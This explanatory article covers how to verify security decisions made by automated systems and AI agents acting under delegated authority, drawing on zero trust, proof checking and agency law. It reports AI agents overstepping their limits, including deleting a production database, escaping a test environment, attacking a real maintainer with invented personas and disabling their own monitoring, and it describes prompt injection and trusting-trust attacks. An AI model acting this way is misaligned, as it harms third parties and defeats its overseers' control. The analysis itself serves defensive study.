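# Verifying automated decisions made under delegated authority in security practice

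## Automated security decisions and delegated authority

An automated security decision is one that a program makes and carries out without a person ruling on the individual case. It concerns who may use a computer system, or whether the system and its data stay safe and available. Firewalls and mail filters have made such decisions for decades by dropping connections or holding back messages. These programs act under delegated authority, which means they may act on a company's network only because the company allows it.

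Isolating a computer is a typical automated security decision. A user at QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. According to Microsoft, whose Defender software was protecting the machine, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. With no action from an analyst, Defender selected isolation 102 seconds later, and 128 seconds after the first alert it had cut the machine off from everything except Defender's own management traffic.

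Locking an account is simpler. Entra, a widely used sign-in service, by default locks an account for one minute after ten failed sign-ins (three for US government customers), and Microsoft lengthens the lock if the account keeps getting locked.

Programs also issue web certificates, the signed files that tie a site's name to a cryptographic key so that a browser can tell the real site from an impostor. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, has relied on automated software since its first certificate in September 2015. Its parent organization, the Internet Security Research Group (2025), reported that by late 2025 Let's Encrypt was frequently issuing ten million certificates a day, or more than a hundred a second.

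The newest kind of case is an AI agent changing a live system. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the working database of PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups, which were on the same storage volume. Tom's Hardware reported that the cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data and changed its interface so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours.

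These programs differ considerably in how much discretion they have. The lockout rule applies a fixed threshold of ten failed sign-ins. Defender uses machine-learning models to weigh many signals, then selects from a short list of responses. The coding agent worked out its own next step.

### A hospital and its containment agent

A fictional hospital makes the vocabulary easier to fix. Its security staff go home at night, and it runs a containment agent that reads alerts and cuts off suspect machines and accounts before an intruder can spread. The containment agent is an AI agent, meaning a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools. The hospital has set these limits:

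- The agent may isolate up to 20 staff laptops an hour.
- It may lock an account for up to four hours.
- It may not touch servers or medical devices.
- It may not delete logs.

Real products have similar designs. Microsoft describes Defender's device isolation as time-limited and lets the customer's security team undo any automatic action. Customers can also exempt particular users, devices and network addresses, though Microsoft advises against it.

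The hospital is the principal, the person or organisation whose authority the decision uses. The agent is the delegate, which can be any program, AI agent or intermediary acting with the principal's authority. The grant is the act or record by which the hospital gives the agent that authority and sets its limits. The scope of a grant is the set of actions, objects, amounts and periods it covers. The hospital's grant covers isolating and locking (actions), staff laptops and accounts (objects), and 20 an hour or four hours at a time (amounts). A complete grant would also state when it starts and ends.

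To use its authority, the agent needs a credential, a piece of data such as a password, key or signed token that it presents to other systems as proof of who it is or what it may do. Credentials limit authority only coarsely. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the simplest type, a fixed secret key, works for whoever holds it, and that a more careful token may carry a label such as "email.send" without specifying the task or the permitted recipients.

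Permission is what a computer system technically lets a delegate do, and authority is what the principal has entitled it to do, though everyday speech does not distinguish the two. If a hospital's management console accepts an agent's credential for every machine on the network, the agent has permission to isolate a server even if the hospital has not given it the authority to do so. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, observe that people keep permission and authority separate through professional norms and a sense of personal accountability, but designers have to build the separation into automated systems. If they don't, the system acts up to the limit of its permissions.

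The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a delegate should hold only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. For the hospital, this means giving the agent a credential that the console rejects when the target is a server. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists least privilege first among its recommendations for AI agents. Least privilege narrows the gap between permission and authority but cannot close it. The hospital wants the agent to isolate only laptops that an intruder controls, and no console has a setting that restricts the agent to those laptops.

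*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, authorization and auditability. Authentication confirms an entity's identity. Authorization determines which actions that identity may take and which resources it may use. Auditability allows all parties to inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. A hospital porter's badge is a rough analogy. Its photograph authenticates him, the list of doors it opens is his authorization, and the door system's log makes his movements auditable.

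Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in the data an AI agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

### Four questions about one decision

At 2:40 one morning the containment agent isolates a laptop on a surgical ward. The security manager arrives at eight and has four things to establish:

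1. Who acted, and for whom?
2. Was the act permitted?
3. Was it right on the facts?
4. Can this be shown afterwards?

Each of these questions needs its own evidence. A good answer to one does not show that the decision was all right overall.

To learn who acted and for whom, the manager checks the credential that came with the request and what ties it to the hospital. South and colleagues want any outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent and identify the human user the agent represents. Knowing this does not settle whether the agent had authority for the request, as the PocketOS deletion illustrates. The deletion request carried an access token, visible in the command that Railway's Abdelwahab reproduced in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Railway's system accepted it. Formally, the customer had asked for the deletion. But according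 to TechSpot, the trouble began as an error in staging, the separate copy of a system that engineers use for tests, and reached live data because the token's permissions were so broad. The token established whose account the request came from, but not that PocketOS had entitled the agent to destroy its live data. More generally, Surapani and colleagues state that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

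An action is permitted if it falls within the scope of the grant. The target on the surgical ward was a staff laptop, the ninth that hour, so the action was permitted. If the agent had instead reacted to a printer driver that a nurse had just installed and that resembled an attacker's tool, it would have disconnected a healthy machine on a ward at night while staying within its limits. Such errors are normal in these systems. Microsoft puts the precision of Defender's containment actions, the share that hit a genuine attack, at 99% or higher. At 99%, one containment in a hundred falls on a user or machine that no attacker controls, even though the customer's settings permit it.

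An agent can also be right about the facts and still exceed its authority. Suppose a worm infects 25 laptops within ten minutes and the agent isolates all 25. Every machine is infected, but the last five isolations exceed the limit of 20 an hour. Bucci and Lu draw the same distinction when they note that a system may perform a task accurately while operating outside its granted authority. Perhaps the hospital should be glad of the extra five isolations, and perhaps it should raise the limit. But the limit exists because an agent that mistook a routine software update for a worm would isolate 25 laptops with the same confidence. Nobody can tell the two cases apart when the agent acts, so the hospital cannot accept a correct decision as a substitute for permission.

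The manager may be satisfied, but a regulator, an insurer or an angry surgeon may later ask for proof, and they have no reason to trust the agent's own summary. According to Bucci and Lu, a useful record captures what authority the system asserted, under what conditions it used that authority, and at what point it decided to act. Without those details, an investigator can see that something happened but may be unable to tell whether the grant allowed it. If the agent can edit its own log, even a correct and permitted isolation is hard to prove.

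A complete and accurate record can still document a bad decision. For example, an attacker could email the hospital a message containing the line "lock the night pharmacist's account", and the agent could read it and comply. The log would correctly record the agent's identity, the hospital's grant, the four-hour limit and the time, but the pharmacist, who did nothing wrong, would be unable to open the dispensing system until morning.

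Authentication, authorization and auditability correspond fairly well to who acted, whether the act was permitted and whether anyone can show it afterwards. None of them establishes whether the facts behind the decision were correct, so an organisation can pass every review of its identity and access controls and still lock out the wrong pharmacist. Auditability also covers only part of what the records need to show. In South and colleagues' sense, it concerns whether claims and credentials remain unaltered, but the surgeon will also want to know what evidence the agent had about her laptop.

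### What AI agents change

The four questions are nearly trivial to answer for a simple lockout rule. The rule fits on one line, anyone can read it in advance, and the number of failed sign-ins determines whether it applied.

An AI agent chooses steps that nobody listed beforehand. Surapani and colleagues describe earlier software agents as working with a predefined set of actions, while current ones turn a goal in ordinary language into a plan and pick their tools as they go. An extreme example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models on a benchmark that measures hacking ability. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the models sought the benchmark's solution by escaping the test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and entering the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. OpenAI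 had deliberately left off the safeguards that it applies to released products, so the episode is better evidence of what such models can do than of how they behave in ordinary use. But whoever writes a grant of authority also has to deal with unlisted steps in less dramatic cases. The hospital's agent might switch off a ward's wireless network when told to stop a malware infection from spreading, and the infusion pumps use the same network as the laptops. The grant does not mention wireless networks, and a human deputy would probably have telephoned someone before switching one off.

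Agents also act faster than people can watch. Certificate software has worked too fast for human review for years, but it repeats one well-understood procedure, whereas an agent's steps are unfamiliar. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate envisages AI running several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps for handling an incident) in parallel and at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. Even in a small organisation, a person who spent two minutes on each of 20 laptop alerts would need 40 minutes, while Defender dealt with the QNET machine in just over two minutes.

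Finally, an agent can pass work to further agents. Surapani and colleagues describe how information is lost at each handover, because the first agent gives a sub-agent a partial description of the task, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the person it is working for. Suppose the containment agent starts two sub-agents, one for each wing of the hospital, and gives each the limit of 20 laptops an hour. Each sub-agent keeps its own count, so together they can isolate 40 laptops in an hour without either exceeding its limit.

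## Why a delegated decision is checked rather than trusted

In security work, trusting a delegate means relying on it without checking the particular act. The hospital trusts its containment agent if the agent isolates a laptop and no person or program examines that isolation. A security manager who doubts the agent but has no time to check its work is still trusting it.

Verifying a decision means confirming, by a check, that it has a stated property. Someone has to state the property because a check covers only what it looks for. For example, a program that compares the target's name with the list of staff laptops verifies that the agent chose a permitted kind of machine, but not that an intruder was using it. The checker is the program or person that verifies the decision.

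Assurance is confidence in a system that is justified by evidence others can examine. The hospital might base it on test results, a review of the agent's design and a year of audited isolations. The manager cannot tell from this evidence whether last night's isolation was correct, so a hospital with plenty of assurance about its agent may still be taking the agent's decision about any single laptop on trust. A manager's good opinion of the supplier is not assurance, because an insurer cannot examine it as it could test results.

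### Zero trust

Zero trust is the security doctrine that rejects trust most explicitly. It began as a reaction against the network perimeter, an older design in which a firewall protects the edge of a company's network and a machine inside can reach most of the rest. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised the case against relying on a single barrier. Kindervag's *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, introduced the zero trust model. The title refers to an industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, crunchy outside and chewy inside.

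Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, a help desk worker at a company that supplied software to American credit bureaus. He could see the clients' passwords, and a crime syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002, and they stole about 30,000 identities. The credit bureaus never noticed. One of their customers, Ford's credit company, discovered the scheme when it reviewed its bills. Kindervag complained that security staff "trust a lot but verify very little", and he changed Ronald Reagan's maxim "trust, but verify" to "verify and never trust". "Never trust, always verify" is the version that lasted, and Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* repeats it.

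*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a reference design for zero trust, which it defines as ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that defenders assume an attacker has already entered. Each request first reaches an enforcement point, the part of the system that allows or refuses actions. The enforcement point passes the request to a policy engine, which grants or denies access based on the organisation's rules, the requester's identity, the state of the requester's device, and circumstances such as time, location and past behaviour. The enforcement point then opens the connection or keeps it closed. Everything beyond that point is an "implicit trust zone", like the departure area of an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint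 is trusted. Rose and colleagues want this zone to be as small as possible.

For each access request, a zero trust system verifies the requester's identity, that its device is in acceptable condition, and that the rules let this requester reach this resource now. In practice, the system can make these checks per session instead of per request, since under the NIST principles it grants access by the session and may have evaluated the requester "sometime recently".

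The system does not verify that a request is wise. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the credentials and work computer of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database. Comparing requests with past behaviour catches some of these cases, but it detects only unusual requests. It can miss the many mistakes that look ordinary, and it can flag the right response to a real outbreak because that response looks very unusual. A later practice guide, which NIST produced with 24 outside collaborators, still limits the stated aim to "secure authorized access".

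### The argument for checking

The case for checking a delegate's decisions, as opposed to its access, needs a longer argument:

1. A valid credential shows who is acting, not that the act is right.
2. A delegate's past reliability does not settle the present case, because someone may have deceived it, altered it or put it in new conditions.
3. Checking a decision is possible, and cheaper than making the decision again.
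4. The checker is more reliable than the delegate, or fails in different ways.

If all four hold, then relying on credentials and track records leaves a risk, and checking reduces it at an acceptable price.

The premise about credentials may overstate what they prove, because, strictly, a valid credential shows only that somebody presented it. Kindervag argued that network traffic cannot establish whether a claimed identity is true, let alone what the sender intends. Rose and colleagues warn that a software agent may log in with a simple key where a person would need a second proof of identity.

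A credential can be evidence of a decision's quality if the principal gives credentials only to delegates with good judgement. For example, a doctor's signature on a prescription is a reason to think that the drug suits the patient, because of the doctor's training and record. But the signature looks the same when she misreads the chart, which is partly why pharmacists check doses. How much a credential shows about quality therefore depends on how much a good record can show.

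An agent's track record is good evidence, but it averages over past cases, and in security an opponent can choose the next one. Even if 99% of an agent's isolations hit a real attack, an attacker who finds a message that fools the agent will send it again, and the agent may be wrong on nearly all of those cases. In 2020, Rose and colleagues already described an attacker tricking a software agent into a task that the attacker had no right to perform. The record also covers only the version of the agent that produced it, so a year of good isolations by the hospital's agent doesn't show how well it will work after the supplier replaces its model.

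New conditions can end a program's good track record even if nobody changes the software. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and its kernel is the small program that checks them. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that running proofs through the kernel and a few outside checkers worked well for many years, with very few serious bugs. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a burst of them were found in the kernel and the other checkers, so the good record had partly reflected how hard the bugs were to find.

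A good record is still a reason to check less often or less closely. It cannot show that tonight's isolation was right.

### The cost of checking

The best evidence that checking takes less work than redoing comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

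Such speed is possible because a formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. It goes all the way down, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains, to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. The checker doesn't search for a proof. It takes each step in turn and confirms that a fixed rule allows it, which is mechanical work. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks on university servers:

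- compiling all 175,187 files;
- listing the axioms that the theorems depend on, which turned out to be only Lean's three standard ones;
- running every file through the kernel again;
- having nanoda, a second checker that other people wrote independently, go through the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems.

All four had finished without errors by 21 November. Understanding the proof takes longer. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

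Checking a result can take a lot of computing power even when it takes less than producing the result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine quickly ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

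No such proof exists for the decision to isolate a laptop. "An intruder controls this machine" is a claim about events in the world, and it cannot be deduced from a set of alerts. The logs may be incomplete, or the intruder may have edited them. To check the claim thoroughly, an analyst would have to gather and weigh the same evidence again, which means remaking the decision. The premise that checking a decision takes less work than making it is therefore false as a general claim.

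Some parts of a decision are easier to check than to make. A few lines of code can confirm that the target is on the list of staff laptops and that the agent has isolated fewer than 20 in the past hour. Some factual claims are also easier to confirm than to discover. The agent may have sifted thousands of alerts to find one malicious file, but a second program can look for that file on that laptop in seconds. The rest of the decision is judgement, such as whether the remote-control software on a ward laptop belongs to an attacker or to the IT department, and checking a judgement takes about as much work as making it.

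Proof can also help verify the software that applies the rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a language called Cedar for writing access rules. According to the Lean website, AWS built models of Cedar in Lean, proved their security properties, and then tested the production code against them. This gives strong grounds for believing that the software applies a written rule correctly, but it cannot show whether a nurse's laptop is infected.

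Even when a proof exists, people have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof of it. A valid proof of something other than the advertised result is harder to spot. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed might assume so.

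For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. After Alpöge's release, volunteers put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that his theorem matched it exactly.

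A security rule has the same weak point. Suppose the hospital's checker blocks requests to isolate any machine labelled "server", but the pharmacy's dispensing database is on a machine that someone labelled a laptop. A request to isolate that machine passes the check, and the pharmacy goes offline.

### Who checks the checker

A check that takes little effort helps only if the checker catches the agent's mistakes. If the hospital cannot rely on the agent without a checker, it seems to need another checker for that checker, and so on without end.

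Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the problem its classic form. His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code, which people can read, into the binary code that a computer runs. He built the attack in stages:

1. He altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a back door that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would soon have noticed.
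2. He added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both alterations into the copy.
3. He compiled this version, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and removed the alterations from the source code.

From then on, every compiler built from the clean source contained the back door, though no source code showed any trace of it. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and that the same trick in a computer's hardware microcode would be almost impossible to detect. In the same way, the source code of the hospital's checker could be clean while the running program approved any request that contained a certain phrase.

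*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect the attack. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the output matches the suspect binary bit for bit, the source accurately represents the binary. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching back door in both compilers. The method still depends on the second compiler being trustworthy.

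Another response to the regress is to make the part that must be trusted very small. Lean comes with a large body of software that helps people write proofs, but errors in it do not affect correctness because every proof must pass Lean's small kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), insists that the kernel must reject bad input itself rather than rely on other components not to produce it. On this reasoning, the console has to refuse the hospital agent's requests to act on servers, because an instruction telling the agent to leave them alone is no safeguard.

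A small core can still fail. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, yet it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of another checker, nanoda. The kernel lacked a check that nanoda made. The proof used an expression that the kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda accepted because of an unrelated bug, since fixed. A checker that copies another's code also tends to copy its errors. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because that part of it was ported from the kernel.

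In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson used the episode to question the practice of independent checking. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura partly answered him two days later, reporting that a search with a cybersecurity AI had found more mistakes in the kernel and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's point about the historical record stands, because researchers had gone looking for these bugs and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem. But the search suggests that separately written checkers usually miss different errors.

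A second checker may add less protection against an attacker who can study both checkers, because the attacker will look for bad acts that both miss. Suppose each checker misses one bad act in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in ten thousand, but if they miss the same acts, the second checker adds nothing.

Lean's developers have since tried to prove the checkers themselves correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof of its consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker as a source of false theorems. This guarantee depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. The compiler or runtime software underneath con-leche could also still have bugs. To guard against those, the developers translated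 con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof ran both versions. The chain of checkers therefore ends in a short list of assumptions that anyone can try to break.

The hospital can copy this arrangement to check whether an action is permitted. A program that consults a list and a counter is short enough to fit on a page, and it cannot be manipulated by email because it does not read email. No similarly simple program can check whether a laptop is really infected. The obvious checker is a second AI model, which may be misled by the same alert as the first, and how often that happens has to be measured.

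### Where the trust goes

"Never trust" is therefore an overstatement. Even Rose and colleagues write about shrinking the implicit trust zone and reducing uncertainties that nobody can eliminate. A principal that verifies its delegate's acts must still trust the people who write the rules, the people who hold the keys, and the checkers.

The checker will enforce the hospital's limit of 20 laptops an hour whether or not it is sensible, so the hospital relies on the judgment of whoever chose it. It also relies on anyone whose credentials can change the rules. Rose and colleagues call the policy engine and the component that carries out its decisions the key components of the entire enterprise, and they warn that an administrator with access to the rules could make unapproved changes or disruptive mistakes. They recommend logging and auditing every change, but then the hospital must rely on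 whoever reads the logs. The hospital also depends on the checker being available. According to Rose and colleagues, an entire enterprise may stop functioning if its policy engine drops off the network.

Moving trust in this way is usually worthwhile. The agent may make hundreds of decisions a night, some based on evidence that an attacker has arranged for it to see. The rules might change a few times a year, during working hours, and several people can read each change before it takes effect. An outside expert can review a one-page checker, so the hospital can base its reliance on assurance. For web certificates, anyone can use public logs to watch what the key holders do.

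Checking doesn't help where nobody can write the rule to check against, as when the hospital wants to isolate only laptops that an intruder controls. There, the hospital still trusts either the agent or the analyst who reviews the agent's work in the morning.

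## What a grant of authority covers

To check whether an act falls within a grant, you have to know what the grant covers, and few grants spell that out. The hospital's limits fit on an index card and don't mention a laptop on loan from another hospital, or most of the other things the containment agent may come across at night. The console still accepts or refuses every request, so where the grant leaves something open, the system's permissions determine by default whether the agent can act.

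The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describe a fictional case in their May 2026 guidance. A company uses an AI agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to files on company devices. A malicious insider tells the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow deletion and no other control prevents it.

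Checking who gave the order would have stopped the insider, but it would not have established what the order covered. Even from a real administrator, "clean up" could have meant compressing old logs, deleting those past their retention date, or deleting all of them. An agent with write access could do any of these. A human technician would probably know that investigators need firewall logs after a break-in, and would ask what the administrator meant.

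### Express, implied and apparent authority

Courts dealt with vague instructions long before software existed. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, such as a lawyer signing for a client or a buyer ordering stock for a shop. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which is not a statute but sets out the rules that courts developed.

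Under the Restatement, a human agent has actual authority if, at the time of the act, the agent reasonably believes that "the principal wishes the agent so to act". The belief must rest on what the principal has communicated to the agent through words or conduct. An agent therefore gets no actual authority from a wish the principal kept private, or from a sincere belief that was unreasonable given the information the agent had.

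Actual authority can be express or implied. Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do. Implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of a free law textbook, gives the example of a driver who takes a package across the country for someone. The driver may buy fuel on the principal's behalf without being told to, but has no authority to sell a house.

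Cases are harder when an authorised act comes with an unrelated one. In the textbook, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for first-edition gaming books. The seller, an enemy from Paul's schooldays, adds a clause that sends Paul's claims over old bullying to private arbitration. Adam may buy the books, but he has no authority to give up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. Similarly, in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a tax and estate-planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney lacked the authority to sign it. The request about the firewall logs likewise adds an unrelated act to routine maintenance.

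Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) notes that apparent authority depends on what a third party believes, not on what the agent believes. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose the hospital introduces a manager to a supplier as the person who approves orders, then privately tells her to stop ordering. She no longer has actual authority, but a supplier who doesn't know this may still be able to hold the hospital to her next order. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent.

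### How well the legal notions fit a program

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus among legal scholars that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense, citing the Restatement's commentary, and lists several writers who disagree. Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), recommend agency law only as an analogy, because they fear that treating software as a legal person would erode accountability. The analogy is still useful for determining what a delegate may do, regardless of who pays for the damage.

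Express authority is the easiest kind to carry over from people to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares actual authority to a software specification, which states what a program is supposed to do. A limit of 20 laptops an hour works equally well as an instruction to a night technician and as a line of code. But specifications, like instructions to people, have gaps, which the law fills with implied authority.

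Implied authority is harder to apply to a program because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is unclear whether a program has beliefs. A court can question a human agent and compare the answers with the agent's conduct. An AI model can answer questions too, but its answers may not match what it does. The same difficulty affects METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which scores each incident partly by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope.

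A principal can get around this by dropping the requirement of belief and keeping the requirement of reasonableness. The auditor then asks whether a reasonable person with the program's information would have thought the principal wanted the act. The Restatement already comes close to this. Unless the agent knows that the principal attaches a special meaning to an instruction, the correct reading is the one a reasonable person in the agent's position would give it. An auditor can apply this test afterwards if the records show what information the program had. The test helps less when the program is deciding whether to act, because a program that misreads its instructions will probably misapply the test too.

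Apparent authority fits programs fairly well because it does not depend on the agent's state of mind. When a company issues an access token, it gives other systems a reason to treat the holder's requests as the company's own. Railway's system treated a request made with the PocketOS token this way, although PocketOS had not wanted its live database deleted. Under the Restatement, withdrawing actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. Similarly, if the hospital retires the agent but forgets to cancel its token, the token still works. South and colleagues argue that a verifiable record of the delegation reduces the need to rely on apparent authority, because outsiders can establish when and under what conditions the AI system may act.

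### Overreach in practice

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal helped complete the user's task, but the user had not explicitly approved it, and the assistant could not reverse it.

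No reasonable person would take a request for a gym class as a request to remove someone else from the queue, so implied authority did not cover the removal. It might have if "necessary" meant only that an act helps to finish the task. The user also had no right to remove other customers from the list, and people cannot grant authority they do not have. The booking system let the assistant do something that neither the assistant nor its principal had the authority to do.

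Much more serious overreach occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

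In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model overreached in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the intended limits. However, some agents overreached even with the correct instructions.

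The agents did not have to break out of the test environment to do this. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls it an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. The paper contrasts this with containment failures such as the Hugging Face break-in, where agents defeated security controls. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had been unclear that models trained to behave as people intend needed that instruction. A human security tester would not need it, so the actions fall outside any reasonable reading of the task.

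One possible defence is that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. During the run, it referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence by replaying the episode without internet access and editing the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary that said DO NOT ATTACK, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A user would normally put such a ban in the instructions,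 and it may carry less weight in a summary.

The model also had poor grounds for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, but any human developer who uses such tools might have one. Even if the model did believe the maintainer was simulated, that belief was not reasonable by the Restatement's standard.

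Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. However, GPT-5.5's recorded reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the limits of the task, so it might well overreach if it had wider permissions. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

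Overreach can also start from an ordinary request. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Three ways to narrow the gap

The strictest remedy is to list the allowed acts and forbid everything else. This removes implied authority, so the driver could not buy fuel unless fuel was on the list. But a simple program can check each request against the list before carrying it out, so nobody has to rely on the agent's interpretation of its instructions. If the patching agent's list had contained only the installation of approved patches, the firewall logs would have survived.

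A list takes work to write, and it fails in cases its author did not foresee. The hospital would have to think of every useful response to an intruder in advance, and its agent would do nothing in an attack that required a different one. Someone also has to keep the list current. The six agencies warn that incomplete or outdated lists may let agents reach resources and commands beyond their intended privileges.

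A principal can instead tell the agent what the work is for and which actions are forbidden. The same guidance recommends clear, constrained objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. The agent can then take sensible steps that nobody listed, and the principal has less to write.

Stating the limits changes how agents behave. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often four coding products did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files, in about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks. Each scenario was run with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. Removing the statement raised the rate of overreach by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. For one product, Claude Code, the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a rise from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey interprets this as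 the agent responding to the sentence about limits, not working out the limits from the task. If that is right, written limits help with the cases they mention but do little for the rest, which are the cases that implied authority is supposed to cover.

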